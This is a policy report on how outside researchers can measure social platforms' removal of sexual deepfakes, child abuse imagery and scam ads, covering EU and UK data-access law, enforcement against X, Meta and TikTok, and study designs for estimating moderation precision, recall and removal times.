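Public data is suited to studying abuse that stays up. It can't show how much a platform removed, how quickly, or whether the removals were correct. Vetted researchers could fill this gap, because under the rules for their access, platforms shouldn't require them to delete data unless the regulator has made that a condition.

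### Enforcement and the risks of scraping

Researchers once had easier access to platform data. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's replacement includes much smaller accounts than CrowdTangle did, but the newer tools are harder to get access to and more restrictive to use.

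For *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues surveyed researchers about the programmes and received 180 responses. Most of those who had applied for data had either heard nothing or been turned down. Of those who never applied, 15 blamed X's application process and 12 blamed Meta's. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey predates several changes to the programmes, so it is better evidence of the kinds of obstacles researchers face than of how common they are now.

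The Commission has enforced the right to public data more actively than the newer right to non-public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* attributes €40 million of the fine to failures on researcher access. The Commission objected to X's narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and ban on scraping. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision also bars platforms from using high prices to restrict research or rejecting people because of where they work or live. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing the problems.

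In October 2025, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta's and TikTok's arrangements for public data also broke the law. These are formal accusations that the companies can contest. In a separate matter, the Commission has accepted Meta's promises to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

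Scraping, in which a program copies what a website displays, doesn't require the research interfaces. It captures AI labels and, if the program returns every hour, can record roughly when a post disappears. But the platform may close the researcher's accounts or sue for breach of its terms, as X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Scraped posts also contain personal data, so privacy law applies even if the platform doesn't object. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their automated accounts raised questions under the platforms' research terms.

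The decision against X reduces the first risk for researchers who qualify under Article 40(12), because a platform can't use its terms to forbid all scraping. It does little to protect an American studying American users, or a journalist who doesn't meet the conditions. Even where scraping is allowed, it can't retrieve a post that the platform blocked at upload or a score that it never displayed.

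### The US and the UK

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 40. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The bill isn't law. American researchers can apply for data under the DSA if they study risks in the EU, but it would be hard to justify a study of how fast platforms respond to Take It Down requests from Americans on that basis.

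The UK regulator, Ofcom, can obtain much more data than researchers can. In February 2026 it sent Meta, TikTok and X legally binding demands for data on their moderation. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reports that the demands covered how many posts the companies had removed or restricted and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in court, and X said complying would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court ruled against them on 30 October.

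The companies had argued that Ofcom was getting round the limits on what it can require in public transparency reports. The court disagreed because information notices and transparency reports have different purposes. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that Ofcom wanted the data for its own use, and that the judges thought publishing it might be unlawful. The ruling strengthens official oversight, but outsiders may never see the data.

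Smart Data Research UK (2026), a public research programme, notes that Ofcom's powers weren't designed to give independent researchers regular access to platform data. A 2025 law lets the government create a separate system for them, but on 30 March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had not yet published a consultation on the rules (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). A taskforce whose report was led by Boutopoulou wants three routes at once: legal protection for scraping in the public interest, data donated by users, and an independent body that would obtain data from platforms and pass it to researchers.

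Data donation, in which users agree to share their feeds, could show researchers what appeared in those feeds, including posts that the platform later removed. Other methods rarely capture this. But people who volunteer may not be typical, and few will donate a private chat in which somebody shared a nude image.

EU regulators also have information that researchers can't check. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of the ads used AI to impersonate public figures. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how many of the impressions involved AI, or how many scam ads Meta stopped before anyone saw them.

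### Matching the measures to the data

The table lists the data each measure needs. "Vetted access" means access under Article 40(4), which exists in law but had produced no approvals by mid-September.

| Measure | Data needed | Who holds it | Route for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A random sample of all posts or all views, including posts later removed, with human judgements | The platform | Vetted access; public data and scraping cover only what remains visible |
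| Precision | A random sample of the posts a tool acted on, with the original content | The platform | Vetted access; successful appeals give a minimum number of errors |
| Recall | The sample for precision, plus a sample of posts the tool left alone; classifier scores make this cheaper | The platform | Vetted access; controlled uploads for labels on harmless files |
| Time to removal | Times of upload, first report and removal, including cases still open | The platform; victims and helplines for their own cases | Vetted access; reporting audits; the EU database for upload and decision dates |
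| Views before removal | View counts over time for each removed post | The platform | Vetted access; frequent scraping for posts researchers already know about |
| Displacement | The same measures on many sites before and after an action, and ways to recognise the same users or images | Several platforms, small sites and operators of hash lists | No single route; scraping, plus a separate application for each very large platform |

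To estimate prevalence, precision or recall, somebody has to look at the posts themselves, including removed ones. To let researchers measure removal times and views, a platform could replace each picture with a random number and share the type of abuse, the relevant times, the reason for removal and hourly view totals. The reason matters because a post that its creator deleted shouldn't count as a success for the platform.

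Platforms also have to keep removed content long enough for someone to check it. If a platform erases removed images after a month and a researcher's application for access takes 80 working days, the images removed in the month she applied will be gone before she gets an answer. Keeping everything would be worse for the people shown, so a regulator could ask the platform to keep a small random sample under strict security. If the platform removes 100,000 posts, a 1% sample would give reviewers 1,000 to judge, enough to estimate precision to within about 3 percentage points.

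Classifier scores can show why a tool misses abuse. Suppose reviewers find 100 sexual deepfakes in a random sample of uploads, and the platform automatically removes anything that scores above 0.9. Sixty of the deepfakes score above 0.9, 25 score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 15 score lower. Without the scores, researchers would know only that the tool missed 40 of the 100, a recall of 60%. With the scores, they could see that lowering the threshold to 0.7 would raise recall to 85%. They could also count the legitimate posts in the sample that score between 0.7 and 0.9, and judge whether catching more deepfakes would justify removing those posts by mistake.

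View logs can show which stage of moderation failed. If a deepfake had 500 views before anyone reported it and 9,500 between the report and its removal, slow review accounted for most of the views. Researchers need only hourly view totals to see this, so the platform doesn't have to share records of what each person watched, which would be far more sensitive.

Displacement is the hardest measure to obtain data for. Researchers have to apply separately for each platform, and a refusal from one regulator or a long dispute with one company could leave the study without some of the data it needs.

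### Material that outsiders may not hold

Researchers can't test every tool by uploading examples. Possessing child abuse imagery is a serious crime in the US, the UK and the EU, and academics have no general exemption. In many places the law also covers synthetic images, so an outsider who generated some to test a platform's filter could be committing several offences. They would also be adding to the material the filter is meant to stop.

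Hash matching is the easiest tool to test lawfully. Makers of antivirus software have long agreed to treat one harmless file as a virus, so that anyone can check whether a scanner works. Platforms could similarly add the hash of a harmless picture to the lists they match uploads against. A tester would upload the picture, then resized and cropped copies, and record which the platform blocked. This would show whether the matching works, but not whether the list is complete or whether a classifier can recognise new abuse.

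Testing a classifier requires real examples and people who are legally allowed to handle them. Hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation already assess child abuse imagery with official permission. When a hotline confirms a new image, it could run the platform's classifier on it just before adding the image's hash to the shared list. The image would be new to the classifier, and nobody would have to create new abuse material or delay blocking the image. If the classifier flagged 700 of 1,000 such images, its recall on them would be 70%, give or take 3 points. The result might not apply to kinds of abuse that hotlines rarely find. Measuring false positives would also require legitimate pictures, including family photographs of children.

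The UK government announced in November 2025 that it would let authorised organisations check whether AI models can produce child abuse imagery. The plan covers the models that generate images, so testing platforms' filters would require similar legal permission, with limits on who may test, where, and what happens to the files afterwards.

Another option is to keep all the material inside the platform and let outsiders control the test:

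1. The platform fixes a complete list of uploads for a certain period, including those it blocked or removed, and gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of the list. Any later change to the list would change the fingerprint.
2. The outside researchers then choose which items to sample, using random numbers that the platform couldn't have known in advance.
3. Reviewers with legal permission judge the items in a secure room, without seeing what the tool decided.
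4. A second reviewer checks some of the judgements, and all of the apparent misses.
5. The researchers receive the counts and calculate precision and recall. They never see the images.

The order of the first two steps prevents the platform from cleaning up the sample the way Meta cleaned up the scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to search for. The platform could still leave items off the list before finalizing it. Testers could guard against this by uploading some harmless files during the period and checking that they appear on it. The method wouldn't suit encrypted messages, which the platform can't read.

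Sexual deepfakes of adults need similar care, even where the law lets researchers possess them. Each new viewer repeats part of the harm, and the person shown hasn't agreed to take part in research. Reviewers can't tell from an image whether that person consented to it, so cases would be easier to judge if the person had already contacted the platform or a helpline. But a sample of such cases would leave out everyone who never reported the image.

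### Privacy, security and help for abusers

Platforms have strong reasons to be careful with personal data. In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Facebook responded by tightening access, which also shut out legitimate researchers. According to Bruns's notes, platforms opposed the details of Article 40 by arguing that researchers would handle sensitive data negligently. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. These sales weaken the platforms' argument about public posts, but not about removed intimate images, which they don't sell.

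Most of the privacy risk comes from giving researchers more detail than a measure needs. Even totals can identify people if the groups are very small. A report that a platform removed three sexual deepfakes in one small town last week could set off a search for the three victims. Publishing monthly figures for larger areas and leaving out very small counts would avoid this with little loss of accuracy. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) support this approach in general terms, since they treat collecting less data as one way for platforms to reduce risks.

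The worry that disclosure helps abusers is strongest for classifier scores. If a scammer could submit a video and see its score, he could keep editing it until the score fell below the threshold. Researchers should therefore work with scores in a secure environment and not publish them for individual files. The exact threshold is less useful to a scammer who can't see the scores, but few readers would need it.

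Publishing recall carries a smaller risk. If a platform reported recall of 90% for images and 50% for video, abusers would learn that video is more likely to stay up. However, they can already learn much of this by posting both and seeing what is removed, which victims and regulators can't easily do. A platform could give the regulator the figures immediately and publish them a few months later, after it has had time to fix the worst gaps, but a delay of years would protect its reputation more than its users.

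Secrecy can also keep the platform from influencing a test. Under Article 40(4), the company learns which data a researcher wants before handing any over. This does little harm if the data are past records that the platform can't alter or delete. But in a study of future moderation, the platform could give the relevant posts special attention. Regulators could reduce that risk by requesting a wider range of data than the researcher needs and letting her choose from it later, but this conflicts with the rule that she may access only what is necessary. Controlled uploads and reporting audits avoid this problem because the platform need not know about them in advance.
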